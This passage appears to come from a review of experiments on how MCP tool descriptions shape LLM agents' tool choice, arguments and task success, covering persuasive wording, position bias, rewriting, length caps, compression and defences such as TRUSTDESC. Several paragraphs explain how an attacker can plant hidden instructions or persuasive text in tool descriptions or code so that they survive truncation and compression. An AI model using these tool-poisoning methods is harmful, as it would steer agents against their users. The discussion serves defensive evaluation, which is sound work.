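Blankenstein and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. Scrambling the parameter text alone shifted their models' choices least, and scrambling the descriptions shifted them much more. But they randomized the explanations of parameters, while Li and colleagues changed the parameters' names and layout. Blankenstein and colleagues also tested older models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo), so both results can be true.

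List position strongly affects which tool a model picks when the text does little to distinguish the options. With identical listings, the first tool's share was 72 points higher than the second's for both of Haochuan Wang's models. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, where only the names differed, all five models picked the first of two tools at least 92% of the time. The preferred position can vary even for the same model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always took the first tool in several of Li and colleagues' comparisons, but took the second nearly four times in five in Haochuan Wang's earlier experiment. Position can also hide the harm a filter does. If the filter makes two descriptions indistinguishable and the tester happens to list the right tool first, a model that defaults to the first tool will look as accurate as before.

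### When one of the tools can't do the job

Haochuan Wang also built pairs in which the praised tool lacked something the request needed. When the tool lacked the required region or language, neither model ever picked it, with or without praise. When the tool's numeric limit was too low, praise raised nano's wrong picks from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. The worst case was a request involving a 300 MB file, where one tool was limited to 5 MB and the other to 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. In an email request with 120 recipients, where the weaker tool allowed 3, praise raised wrong picks from 0% to 20%.

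Removing the praise from these descriptions raised the share of trials in which Nano chose the capable tool from 49% to 84%. Removing the praise and also putting the limits into structured fields raised it to 88%.

These figures come from four subject areas for nano and two for mini, and Haochuan Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data. The analysis is also provisional until two raters have checked that the praise contains no factual claim. Even so, small models seem to do badly when a sales pitch appears next to a number.

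Li and colleagues tested whether models choose the right tool when one detail of its description matters to the request. They offered two email tools that differed only in an optional `cc` field, for copying in another recipient. When the request mentioned no copy, either tool would do, and the tool with `cc` got 45% to 63% of the calls. When the request asked for a copy, all five models picked that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. After the researchers renamed that tool's `to` parameter `recipient_id`, three of the five models picked it in only 53% to 67% of the trials that needed it, down from 100%.

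### Which designs can tell the two apart

In Wang and colleagues' competition test, Blankenstein and colleagues' benchmark and most of Li and colleagues' comparisons, every tool on offer can do the job, so the results measure the share of choices each tool gets. Faghih and colleagues also score whether the model used either tool correctly, which would detect an edit that made it skip the tool or fill in wrong arguments. Their design still can't detect a wrong choice of tool, because both tools can do the job.

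Detecting a wrong choice caused by wording requires pairs of tools like Haochuan Wang's, where the wording favours one tool and the facts favour the other. The `cc` test has the further advantage of keeping the tools the same and changing only the request. If a filter removes a difference between two descriptions, requests that don't depend on that difference show how much each tool's share of selections changes, and requests that do depend on it show how much accuracy is lost.

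Blankenstein and colleagues' proposed remedy for uneven shares could provide another way to separate a model's ability to recognize suitable tools from its preferences among them. A small model, Qwen3-14B, first lists every tool that can handle the request, and a program then picks one at random. Of the tools listed, 99.6% were suitable, but the lists left out 11% of the suitable tools, and 23% when only two tools were suitable. None of these studies ran the listing step before and after a defence had cut the descriptions. That comparison would show directly whether the remaining text still lets a model recognize the right tools.

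In real descriptions, the same sentence often contains both persuasion and fact. Suppose a parcel tool's description says it "works with every major carrier". A filter for sales language might well delete this because it sounds like advertising, but for a customer whose parcel is with a large foreign carrier, it's the reason to choose that tool.

Pushy wording may also help when there is no rival tool and the model might otherwise make no call. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) tried three wordings of a tool description on graph problems. Phi-4, a small open model, called the tool in 45%, 92% and 77% of episodes, while Llama-3.1-8B stayed between 79% and 87%. A sentence telling the model to use a tool whenever possible is pure persuasion when an equivalent tool is available, but it might be what gets a weak model to make the call when there is no alternative.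 A filter that removed the sentence would then lower accuracy, and comparisons of equivalent tools could not detect the loss.

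## Experiments on how descriptions affect arguments and task completion

A model can pick the right tool and still fill in its parameters badly. In the stock-price scenario from Hasan and colleagues, the model fetched several years of prices because the tool's description didn't name the date parameters or give their format.

The engineers in the scenario then try a fork (a modified copy) of the server whose description names `start_date` and `end_date` and gives the format as yyyy-mm-dd. The model starts requesting only the dates it needs.

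No measurements support the scenario, and if the fork also added the two dates to the input schema, the model gained a new option as well as clearer text. Still, a tester could miss a fault like this because simple requests, such as "show the last month of prices", don't trigger it. A question about what happened around last March would trigger it, but the agent still answers, so the task success rate may barely change while the responses get larger and cost more.

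### Rewriting 202 tool descriptions

Hasan and colleagues tested whether better descriptions help agents finish real work using MCP-Universe, a benchmark of 231 tasks on 18 servers with 202 tools. The tasks cover finance, repository management, 3D design, location navigation, browser automation and web searching. Programs run an average of 3.3 checks on the results of each task, and a task counts as solved only if it passes all of them.

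GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new descriptions using each tool's original description, its input schema and the rubric from the survey. Each new description covered the tool's purpose, guidelines, limitations and parameters. The researchers left out examples at this stage because a model that has never seen a tool run is likely to make them up.

To get real examples, they wrote small tasks for each tool by hand and ran them in Claude Desktop, a chat application that can call MCP tools. Each tool got at least one task that should work and one that should fail or return nothing. For the stock-price tool, a request for Salesforce's prices from 1 November to 2 December 2020 worked, but a request for 2 December alone returned nothing because the tool needs a range longer than zero days. GPT-4.1 mini then merged its drafts with the logs of these runs. The rubric's sixth component, length and completeness,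 got no text of its own, since a description that covers the other five is long enough.

The three models that had graded the survey's descriptions then graded the new ones. The median score for every component rose from 2 or lower to 4.7 or higher, out of 5. This increase isn't very informative, because GPT-4.1 mini wrote the new descriptions to fit the rubric and was also one of the three judges.

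A defender could use this procedure to rewrite tool descriptions as a defence, although Hasan and colleagues didn't test it against attacks. It would take a lot of work, since someone has to write and run at least two tasks per tool.

### What the agents did with the new text

The researchers ran GPT-4.1 and three open-weight models, Qwen3-Coder-480B, GLM-4.5 and the smaller Qwen3-Next-80B, all from 2025. A client module replaced the original descriptions with the new ones and left the servers unchanged. Each cell below gives the result with the original descriptions, then with the new ones.

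| Model | Tasks solved | Average share of checks passed | Average steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% to 29.4% | 41% to 47% | 5.2 to 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% to 26.0% | 38% to 43% | 7.8 to 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% to 25.3% | 41% to 45% | 7.3 to 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% to 21.2% | 33% to 39% | 9.5 to 7.0 |

The paper reports that task success across these four models rose by a median of 5.85 percentage points, with an increase of 11.3 points for GPT-4.1 but only 0.6 for GLM-4.5. Partial completion, the average share of checks passed, rose by a median of 15.12% in relative terms, and by 4 to 6 percentage points in absolute terms. The number of steps rose by a median of 67.46%, although Qwen3-Next took about a quarter fewer.

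The differences between domains are larger. The next table converts the published percentages into numbers of tasks solved.

| Domain | Tasks | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3-Coder | GLM-4.5 | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 40 | 16 to 23 | 16 to 29 | 20 to 27 | 20 to 26 |
| Repository management | 33 | 2 to 7 | 1 to 6 | could not run | 6 to 6 |
| 3D design | 19 | 5 to 6 | 5 to 4 | 5 to 5 | 0 to 2 |
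| Location navigation | 45 | 4 to 14 | 4 to 7 | 8 to 8 | 5 to 6 |
| Browser automation | 39 | 9 to 10 | 10 to 9 | 6 to 6 | 5 to 5 |
| Web searching | 55 | 6 to 6 | 6 to 5 | 15 to 10 | 0 to 4 |

Across the 23 combinations of model and domain that ran, the models solved 57 more tasks with the new descriptions, and 33 of those were in finance. Browser automation and web searching together show no net gain. (The domain figures don't always match the overall ones. Qwen3-Coder's imply 42 solved tasks with the original descriptions, while its overall rate implies 46.)

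Hasan and colleagues report that performance got worse in 16.67% of cases, or 4 of the 24 combinations. In three of the four, the model solved one task fewer. Agents vary from run to run, so a difference of one task could easily be chance, as could three of the 13 improvements. The only large drop was GLM-4.5's in web searching, from 15 tasks to 10. Some or all of that drop could be due to a change of search server, which the researchers made because the benchmark's original search service allows only 250 free queries a month.

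### The only comparison with its own baseline

For GPT-4.1, Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5, the results with the original descriptions come from the paper that introduced MCP-Universe. Hasan and colleagues didn't rerun them because of the expense. They estimate that one run costs $75 to $600 per model, so rerunning all three would have cost at most $1,800. Differences in set-up or chance may therefore explain part of the change measured for these three models, including the large increase in steps.

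Only Qwen3-Next ran with both sets of descriptions in the same set-up. It solved 36 tasks with the originals and 49 with the new ones. The researchers checked this difference with McNemar's test, which ignores the tasks whose outcome stayed the same and compares the number gained, b, with the number lost, c:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The net gain of 13 tasks, with a reported p-value of 0.02, implies that the model gained roughly 20 tasks and lost between 6 and 10 that it had solved with the original text. Some of those losses are probably random variation, but a tester who looks only at the net change would miss them.

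The p-value therefore applies to a 5.6-point gain in one model, although the paper attaches it to the 5.85-point median. That model also received the least new text. Its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) is relatively short, so the researchers gave it only the purpose, guidelines and limitations. This means the study's best-controlled result can't show whether explaining parameters or adding examples helps.

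Qwen3-Next's average step count fell from 9.5 to 7.0, yet the paper also reports that the model took more steps than before on 74% of tasks. Both can be true only if a minority of very long runs became much shorter. The claim that richer descriptions make agents take more steps therefore depends mostly on the three models with borrowed baselines.

### Why more text can make an agent worse

MCP-Universe limits the number of steps per task, so extra steps can cause failures. With the new descriptions, a median of 17 tasks per model failed despite passing at least 80% of their checks, often because the agent reached the limit. In one Google Maps task, Qwen3-Next took 19 steps with the new text, up from 9, and passed 10 of 11 checks, up from 8. Its partial completion improved, but the task still counted as a failure.

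Rewritten descriptions can also contain unhelpful text. The guidelines in the stock-price tool's new description included facts that an agent could hardly guess, such as that the end date should be one day later than expected because the tool returns the previous day's closing price. But the limitations included the sentence "this contradiction requires disambiguation before relying on intraday availability". GPT-4.1 mini had apparently found a conflict in its material and written a comment about it into text meant for another model, which had no way to resolve it. GPT-4.1 solved more finance tasks when its descriptions contained only the purpose and guidelines.

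Long descriptions also take up space. Hasan and colleagues had to trim the text for Qwen3-Next, and they had to leave out examples in browser automation for every model because those examples were too long to fit.

Correct text can mislead an agent when it doesn't apply to the task. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a benchmark for agents that query databases, tests this with text about datasets instead of tools. In the main experiments, each agent received a description of the databases and hints about quality problems in the data. The researchers then removed either the hints alone or both the hints and the description. Accuracy changed by at most 5 points in either direction. The researchers attribute the increases to hints covering a whole dataset, so a hint needed for one question can mislead the agent on another.

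Removing both kinds of text made the three agents issue 3 to 9 more tool calls per trial, because they explored the databases to find the missing information. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to cut text, but it may not carry over to tool metadata. An agent can look up a table's columns at almost no risk. It usually can't read a tool's code, so it has to call the tool to learn how it behaves, and a trial call to something like the parcel company's `reschedule_delivery` costs the customer a fee.

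### Usage examples and parameter descriptions

Task success depends on much more than arguments, so it's an imprecise measure of what parameter text contributes. In the *MCP-Flow* results, most of the model's errors were in the arguments rather than in the choice of tool.

The most direct figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025), which announced a feature that lets developers attach sample calls to a tool's definition. In the company's internal testing, these examples raised accuracy "on complex parameter handling" from 72% to 90%, cutting errors by nearly two-thirds. The post doesn't give the model, the number of calls or the scoring method, and Anthropic was promoting the feature, so the figure shows a large effect is possible but not how common it is.

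The post's example, a tool called `create_ticket` that files support tickets, makes the effect plausible. Its schema defines `due_date` as text, which leaves at least three plausible ways to write the date. It doesn't specify whether a reporter's ID looks like "USR-12345" or "12345", or when to include the reporter's contact details. It also has fields for escalating a ticket but doesn't specify how they relate to the ticket's priority.

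Anthropic adds three sample calls: a critical bug with every field filled in, a feature request with a reporter but no contact details or escalation, and a ticket with only a title. A model can infer the date and ID formats from these, along with the convention that only urgent tickets need escalation.

A filter that deletes commands would leave these samples alone, because they contain none. Structuring the definition could preserve the date format and the ID pattern, but probably not the convention about urgent tickets, which nobody has written down. An attacker could also misuse the samples, for example by putting an address they control in a contact field and hoping the model copies it.

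Anthropic expects usage examples to help less for tools with a single obvious parameter and for standard formats such as web addresses. Faghih and colleagues' results fit this, since adding an example to one of two identical tools barely changed how often GPT-4.1 used at least one of them correctly. The model could still choose the tool without the example, which dilutes any gain, but a large improvement would probably have shown up.

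Anthropic's advice to developers has also shifted toward examples. Its older *Choosing a model* called examples less important than descriptions. Its newer tool guide still puts descriptions first but suggests sample inputs for tools with nested or format-sensitive parameters. Hasan and colleagues found no significant loss of task success when they removed examples, but their samples were small and they did not count correct arguments.

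The evidence on parameter descriptions is thinner. In *Think-Augmented Function Calling*, Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026) report more accurate parameters on ToolBench, a large tool-use benchmark. Their method adds a "think" parameter, where the model writes its reasoning before filling in the others, and also optimizes the parameter descriptions. Because the result combines both changes, it doesn't show how much the descriptions contributed.

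### When the description is false

Adding or removing description text tests how an agent behaves when it knows more or less about a tool, but how it behaves when the description is false also matters for security. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has a subtitle about measuring MCP behaviour under misleading descriptions, but the study compared documentation with code and ran no agents.

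Their program read the code of 10,240 servers and traced which functions call which. A language model then listed the features it found in the code and those claimed in documentation such as the README. The program converted both lists into vectors and calculated how much of the code's functionality the documentation covered.

| Share of functionality that matches | Servers |
|---|---|
| All | 5,303 |
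| 80% to 100% | 3,544 |
| 40% to 80% | 1,079 |
| Below 40% | 314 |

The last two groups make up about 13% of the sample. Li, Ma and colleagues count functions that exist in the code but not in the documentation, such as one that terminates other processes on the computer. They deliberately ignore cases where the documentation claims something that the code doesn't do, because they don't consider these a security risk. For arguments, these cases are more worrying, because a description of an option that doesn't exist might well make a model fill in a parameter wrongly, while an undocumented function is unlikely to.

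Their example of an inconsistent tool also shows a limit of measuring argument accuracy. The tool, `query_user_profile`, takes a user's ID as its only parameter and is described as looking up that user's profile. In one version of the code, it looks up the profile and also updates the user's last access time. In another, it deletes the user's record and reports success. The model would pass the same correct ID in both cases, so a tester who checked only the arguments would mark both calls as correct.

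None of these studies gave a model a false parameter description and counted the wrong arguments that followed. Wang and colleagues found thousands of parameters whose stated meaning was wrong, but their experiments measured which tool the model picked. A tester could run the missing experiment with little effort, for instance by swapping the day and the month in a tool's stated date format and counting how many calls follow the false version.

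### How much a restriction can take away

The content of a tool description affects how much work agents complete, but unevenly. Hasan and colleagues found gains ranging from none in some domains to 32.5 points for Qwen3-Coder in finance. A defender who wants to cut text is more concerned with how much an agent could lose.

With the original descriptions, the four models solved between 16% and 25% of the MCP-Universe tasks, so even a filter that made every tool useless would lower their scores by at most 25 percentage points. In 3D design and web searching, Qwen3-Next solved nothing with the original text, so no filter could have lowered its score. A benchmark this hard for the tested models can therefore make a damaging defence look nearly harmless. Larger losses are possible in finance, where the models solved 40% to 50% of the tasks with the original text.

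The gains from adding text suggest that if a defence cut a full description back to the level of a typical public one, performance might fall by roughly 6 points on a mixed set of tasks like this one, and by 15 points or more in finance. This assumes that removing text undoes the benefit of adding it, which these experiments did not test for whole descriptions.

The same 6-point figure shouldn't be used for defences that cut the short descriptions most public tools already have. Those descriptions are often one sentence about what the tool does, and that sentence may help an agent more than everything GPT-4.1 mini added after it.

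## Experiments that shorten, strip or restructure descriptions

Hasan and colleagues also shortened their rewritten descriptions to find out which parts had helped. They tested five pairs of model and task domain, three where the full rewrite had raised task success and two where it had lowered it. For each pair they ran the full description, a version without examples, and four short versions that combined the tool's purpose with one other component. They kept the purpose in every version because an agent can't use a tool without knowing what it does. The table converts their percentages into numbers of tasks solved.

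| Components kept | Finance, GPT-4.1 (40 tasks) | Location, GPT-4.1 (45) | Repository, Qwen3-Coder (33) | 3D design, Qwen3-Coder (19) | Web search, GLM-4.5 (55) | Total (192) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 23 | 14 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 57 |
| All except examples | 22 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 52 |
| Purpose and guidelines | 27 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 52 |
| Purpose and examples | 25 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 50 |
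| Purpose and limitations | 19 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 49 |
| Purpose and parameter explanation | 16 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 40 |

No version of the descriptions was best in every domain. With the same model, the version containing purpose and guidelines did best in finance and nearly worst in location navigation. Agents solved the most tasks overall with the full description, but it ranked first without a tie only in location navigation.

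Purpose and parameter explanation together did worst overall, with 40 tasks solved, compared with 41 for the same pairs with the original text. This is surprising if wrong arguments are a common failure. One possible reason is that the parameter text repeated some of what the agent could still see in each tool's input schema.

Every version in the table contains a clear purpose and at least one other component, so the experiment gives little evidence about the effect of cutting a description until it is as bare as most public ones.

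### What a non-significant result leaves open

Hasan and colleagues conclude that removing examples doesn't significantly reduce performance. They used Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to three or more versions run on the same tasks. They ran it separately for each model and domain combination, and every p-value was above 0.20.

A p-value that high means chance could easily produce a difference of the observed size. It doesn't show that the true difference is zero, and with so few tasks the test could miss a large one. In location navigation, GPT-4.1 solved nine tasks with both the full text and the version without examples, five only with the full text, and three only without examples. When eight outcomes differ, the exact form of McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if all eight go the same way, so the smallest loss it could have detected there is 8 tasks out of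 45, or nearly 18 points.

Pooling the five pairs helps a little. Hasan and colleagues published pooled counts for the full description against the best reduced version in each pair. Of the 192 tasks, 46 succeeded with both versions, b = 15 only with the reduced one and c = 11 only with the full one. The difference and its standard error are

d = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

The reduced versions score 2.1 points higher, with a 95% interval from 3.1 points lower to 7.3 points higher. This estimate is biased in their favor because the researchers picked each winning version after seeing the scores.

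Without examples, agents completed 5 fewer of the 192 tasks, a drop of 2.6 points. If removing them changed as many individual outcomes as the comparison above, the interval runs from a loss of 7.8 points to a gain of 2.6. The data are therefore consistent with no loss, but also with a loss larger than the 5.85-point median gain from the entire rewrite.

Hasan and colleagues also support shorter text with a test showing that the full and reduced versions tend to succeed on the same tasks, with a φ coefficient (a correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes) of 0.51 to 0.91. But almost any two working versions would agree to some extent, because some tasks are easy and others are nearly impossible. If an agent solves 20 of 40 tasks with the full text and only 10 of those same 20 with the short text, φ is 0.58 and the p-value is below 0.001, even though the agent solves half as many tasks.

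In the pooled counts, 26 tasks changed outcome, but the net change was four tasks. Satish, Sinha and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Beyond Token Savings*, where they compressed agents' working histories across nearly 35,000 runs. Compression policies with similar overall success could solve different tasks.

### Length caps already in use

Agent clients already shorten tool metadata, mostly to save money and space. According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent, Claude Code, truncates each tool description and each server's instructions at 2 KB. Anthropic advises server authors to put critical details near the start.

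One open-source client cuts every tool description at 2,048 characters and adds a note that the text was truncated. A comment in its code explains that servers generated automatically from API documentation regularly send descriptions of more than 30 KB, and a single one can swell the system prompt and break the caching that providers use to make repeated text cheaper. The cap keeps less than 7% of such a description.

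Claude Code also holds back most tool metadata by default. At the start of a session, the model sees only tool names and server instructions, and it has to search for a tool to get the full definition. It therefore decides whether to look up a tool based on the tool's name and the server author's instructions.

Tool names also have length limits. In *Enforce Character limits for MCP tools with Tool API*, yautja_cetanu reports a bug in a plugin that limited tool names to 64 characters. Claude Code's prefix pushed some names over the limit, and the API returned an error. According to *MCP Tool Name Shortening*, the ToolUniverse tool library now shortens names automatically for MCP clients.

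The length limits closest to a security measure come from Chrome's guidance on WebMCP, which is still in trial and lets a website offer tools to an agent in the browser. This security guidance for tool developers (Google, 2026) recommends at most 500 characters for a tool description, 150 for each parameter description and 30 for each name. They are meant to help honest authors avoid triggering an agent's guardrails, and the guidance doesn't present them as hard limits.

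Google (2026) advises agent developers to use token limits as one defence against prompt injection, reasoning that more untrusted text gives an attacker more room. Its specific rule is for tool responses, which the agent should reject if they are too long. Google also warns that truncation can lose information.

Neither company publishes accuracy before and after its limit.

### A 500-character cap on a sample description

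Many authors put their parameter notes last, as programmers do when they document a function. Here is a longer invented description for the parcel company's `reschedule_delivery`, written that way:

```
Moves a parcel delivery to a new date and returns the new delivery window.
Use it only after the customer has agreed to the date.
To look up a delivery without changing it, call get_delivery.
Each change charges the customer a fee, so do not repeat a call that has already worked.
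Parcels already on the van cannot be moved.
If the depot is closed on that date, the tool books the next working day.
Parameters:
parcel_id: the 12-digit number on the label, without spaces.
new_date: the new date as yyyy-mm-dd, at most 14 days ahead.
time_slot: am or pm. Leave it out unless the customer asks.
```

Counting each line break as one character, this is 592 characters long. A cap at 500 removes the last 92, about 16% of the text. All six sentences of general guidance survive, and so does the note on `parcel_id`. The note on `time_slot` disappears, and the text now ends:

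```
new_date: the new date as yy
```

That fragment could do more harm than no note, because a model might read it as a request for a two-digit year. The 14-day limit is also gone. A tester who measured only tool-selection accuracy would see no change, because everything that helps the model choose this tool is still there.

If the author had put the parameter notes first, the same cap would have cut the sentences about parcels on the van and closed depots. Losing those does less harm, because the server can reject a request to move a parcel on the van and can return the date it booked. Moving the three notes into the input schema avoids the loss. The remaining description is 398 characters long, and each note fits easily within 150.

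The length cap does little against an attacker, who can put the hidden instruction in the first line. It mainly hurts honest authors who write long descriptions.

### Losing the end of the text

*Control Under Compression* (Hou and Yang, 2026) comes closest to testing such a cap. Hou and Yang compressed everything an agent reads before its task (the standing instructions and tool documentation), which averaged about 1,450 tokens before compression. They wrote nine such texts for jobs like calendar work, refund escalation and incident triage, and gave each 25 test tasks. They ran three Qwen models (Qwen3.6-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Qwen3.7-Plus), and programs checked whether the agent reached the right end state without breaking any rules. With the full text, agents succeeded in 93.8% of runs.

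| Share of text kept | Truncated, keeping the first part | Whole sections selected | Rewritten by a small model | Individual rules selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 55.4% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 22.1% | 67.9% | 37.8% | 49.5% |
| 35% | 16.6% | 47.0% | 19.9% | 39.0% |

Cutting off the last quarter of the text lowered success by 38 points, while removing a quarter by selecting whole sections lowered it by 1.4 points and cut input tokens per run by about a fifth. The method of cutting mattered far more than the amount, at least for a mild cut. Cutting the text to half its length seriously lowered success with every method.

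The 38 points are probably too high an estimate for the effect of capping a single tool's description. Hou and Yang switched off the models' built-in function calling, so the text also had to tell the model how to write an action as JSON. Cutting those instructions can break every call the agent makes, whereas a client that shortens one description can't do that. Across the experiment, nearly 80% of the failed runs failed while a tool was executing, and another 20% produced output that the program couldn't read.

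Hou and Yang planned in advance to compare selecting individual rules with rewriting, once with 35% of the text kept and once with 25%. Selecting rules did better by 19 points at 35% and by 4 points at 25%, but neither difference was significant. Even the 19-point difference had an adjusted p-value of 0.16, because the difference between the methods ranged from 23 points in one direction to 84 in the other across the nine texts.

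General-purpose compressors seem to be a poor choice for tool descriptions. LLMLingua shortens a prompt by dropping the words that a small language model scores as least informative. When Hou and Yang used it to halve the text, agents succeeded in 10% of runs, and they never succeeded when the text was cut to a quarter of its length.

### Compressing schemas and changing their format

Researchers were shortening tool documentation before MCP existed. EASYTOOL (2024) rewrote long, inconsistent documentation as short instructions in a uniform style. Its successors also change the format in which the model reads a tool.

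Sakizli (2026), in *TSCG*, converts JSON tool definitions into typed signatures with fixed rules and no language model. His example is a file-search tool whose JSON definition takes about 120 tokens. The converted version takes about 45:

```
search_files(query:str path?:str)
|Search files by content or pattern
```

The question mark shows that `path` is optional. The conversion's formal definition requires it to preserve all the meaning, but this example omits the original's statements that the path is a directory and that the pattern applies to filenames.

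Sakizli compared three ways of giving models the same tools, to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the shortening. In native function calling, the provider's API inserts the JSON definitions, and in the plain-text condition, the developer pastes the same JSON into the prompt. His accuracy score weights tool selection at 60% and parameters at 40%.

| Model | Tools | Native function calling | Same JSON as plain text | Typed signatures | Tokens saved against native |
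|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16 | 74.0% | 51.1% | 85.2% | 50.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 50.1% |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 55.5% | 45.7% | 56.5% | 6.2% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 70.0% | 55.0% | 79.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 51.9% | 78.3% | 81.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43 | 82.4% | 98.2% | 91.6% | 11.4% |

Moving identical JSON from the API into the prompt changed accuracy by between −23 and +26 points. A tester who puts restricted metadata into the prompt as text and compares it with native function calling would therefore measure the effects of both the restriction and the format change, and the format change could easily hide the effect of the restriction.

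The typed signatures beat native function calling in all six rows, but GPT-5.2 with 43 tools scored even higher when given the uncompressed JSON as text. On a set of heavy production schemas, Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model, scored 80% with signatures and 75% with plain-text JSON, and the signatures used 56.6% fewer tokens.

Small models benefited from the change of format but not from compression. For Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model that failed completely on JSON definitions with 20 tools, switching to plain text raised accuracy by 92 points, and compression then lowered it by 7. Across six small models, the effect of compression ranged from a loss of 23 points to a gain of 0.3. Qwen3 14B lost 6.6 points on average with full restructuring and gained 4.4 when the program removed only filler words. Much of the difference was in how well it filled in parameters. With ten tools, it scored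 97.8% on this when only filler words were removed and 84.7% with full restructuring.

These results come from a single author testing his own software on his own benchmark, with only 20 tasks per model in several of the tests. After correction for multiple testing, 9 of 107 comparisons were significant. For Claude Sonnet 4 with 43 MCP tools, the table shows a gain of 5 points, but another test in the paper shows a loss of 1.7. The large format effects are hard to dismiss, but I wouldn't put much weight on gains of a few points.

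An independent benchmark gives some support for this. On 20 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, signatures raised Claude Sonnet 4's score from 85.7% to 93.2% and cut token use by 46.8%.

Other work reports savings without a matching accuracy figure. *SkillReducer* (2026) compressed the descriptions of 600 agent skills by an average of 48%. In a separate sample, 148 of 198 compressed skills (about 75%) passed the paper's check for faithfulness to the original.

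Cutting metadata can also help an agent by leaving it less to read. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20.5% when a filter picked out the relevant tools for each task and 15.5% when it saw all 158 tools. The researchers attribute the difference to the length of the combined descriptions. But the filter also removed most of the wrong tools, so shortening all 158 descriptions might not have the same benefit.

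### Names and schemas without descriptions

The most drastic restriction short of blocking a tool is to delete its description and leave the name, parameters and types. Sakizli tested this as a baseline, apparently with Claude Sonnet 4. With 16 tools, bare signatures scored 87.0%, against 87.8% for signatures with a short description. With 50 similar tools, the scores were 98.5% and 100%. The loss was concentrated in requests that needed several tools in sequence, where accuracy was 75.0% without descriptions and 87.5% with them. These results fit tools like `search_files`, whose names already describe what they do.

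A more specialized agent lost much more. In *Automating Android Build Repair* (2025), researchers built an agent that fixes broken Android builds, then hid parts of its tools' metadata. They replaced names such as `run_build` with labels such as `tool_A` and masked the keywords in the descriptions in a similar way.

| What the model saw | Builds repaired |
|---|---|
| Full names and descriptions | 74.0% |
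| Masked names | 73.5% |
| Masked descriptions | 63.4% |
| Both masked | 64.9% |
| No special tools, only a command line | 54.3% |

Masking the descriptions lowered performance by 10.6 points, and the tools' informative names did not compensate. But the agent with both names and descriptions masked outperformed the one with only a command line, so a tool's structure helps even without meaningful text. The difference between the last two masked conditions is small and opposite to the expected direction, so it's probably noise.

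Short descriptions may also cause errors that the agent later repairs. *Benchmarking AI Agents for Hardware Design Automation via MCP Tool Calling* (2026) tested seven open models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemma 4 31B, with comprehensive and with minimal tool descriptions. With minimal descriptions, a measure called TFR rose for every model and roughly doubled for most. TFR is presumably the rate of failed tool calls, since the weakest model scores highest on it. It rose from 3.1% to 8.1% for Gemma 4 31B and from 22.5% to 27.3% for Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark's ECC score, on which stronger models generally do better, fell by between 0.1 and 9.5 points for six of the seven models but rose by 4.9 points for Gemma 4 31B. If this reading of the two measures is right, the agents often tried again after a failed call.

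When a tool definition is cut down to little more than names, the wording of those names matters more, at least for small models. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) renamed tools and parameters to suit the model using them. New tool names raised Llama 3.1 8B's tool selection on one benchmark from 58.1% to 62.9%, and new parameter names raised Llama 3.2 3B's identification of parameters from 20.0% to 23.8%. A defender who deletes descriptions could recover a few percentage points by renaming tools and parameters this way, which would also stop the tool's author from choosing the names.

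### No direct test of a security cap or a security format

None of these experiments measured how much accuracy agents lose under a length cap or typed format chosen for security. Hou and Yang truncated a whole set of instructions, and Sakizli's typed signatures keep a sentence written by the tool's author, which a security format would remove. Sakizli's baseline without descriptions comes closest, but it keeps the names the author gave the tool and its parameters, and it has no fields for facts such as whether a call is destructive.

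The experiments also assume that the descriptions are honest. Hou and Yang's best method under tight limits ranked sections by type and kept the top ones whole, with instructions for writing actions near the top. If a client applied this method to third-party descriptions, an attacker could label a hidden instruction as the most important type of section, and the compressor would keep it and drop the honest text around it.

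## Security studies that rewrite or filter descriptions and report accuracy

Researchers who build defences against tool poisoning sometimes check how well the defended agent handles ordinary tasks. Most treat the result as reassurance that the defence hasn't broken the agent, and give it much less attention than the attack figures. Five studies from 2026 include such a check or something close to it. They cover rewriting descriptions, disguising tool names, deleting suspicious sentences, separating tools from each other and rejecting tools.

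### From a tool's code to a new description

Ye and colleagues published TRUSTDESC in April 2026. Their system discards the third party's tool description and writes a new one from the code in three steps.

It starts by extracting the tool's code, because one server often implements many tools in a shared codebase. A program looks for the function that runs when the model calls the tool, based on the usual ways developers register tools. This worked for 46 of the 52 tools in the study, and a language model located the function for the other six. The program then follows every function call from there and collects the code it reaches. Some of this code never runs for this particular tool, so a language model goes through the functions one at a time, checks how the tool calls each one, and removes the parts that can't run.

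An Excel charting tool shows why the trimming matters. It calls a function with an optional style setting that can add gridlines, but the tool never uses that setting. Given the untrimmed code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 incorrectly wrote that users could customize the chart's style. Given the trimmed code, even gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, described the tool correctly.

In the second step, a model writes a short summary, a list of what the tool can do and an input schema. A dishonest author could also plant persuasive text in the code, so the system first deletes all comments, cuts function and variable names to 20 characters, and has another model remove flattering words from those names. Honest programmers use comments to record units, formats and warnings, so deleting them could itself reduce accuracy. Ye and colleagues conclude from their overall results that the remaining code is sufficient,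 but those results don't isolate the effect of deleting comments.

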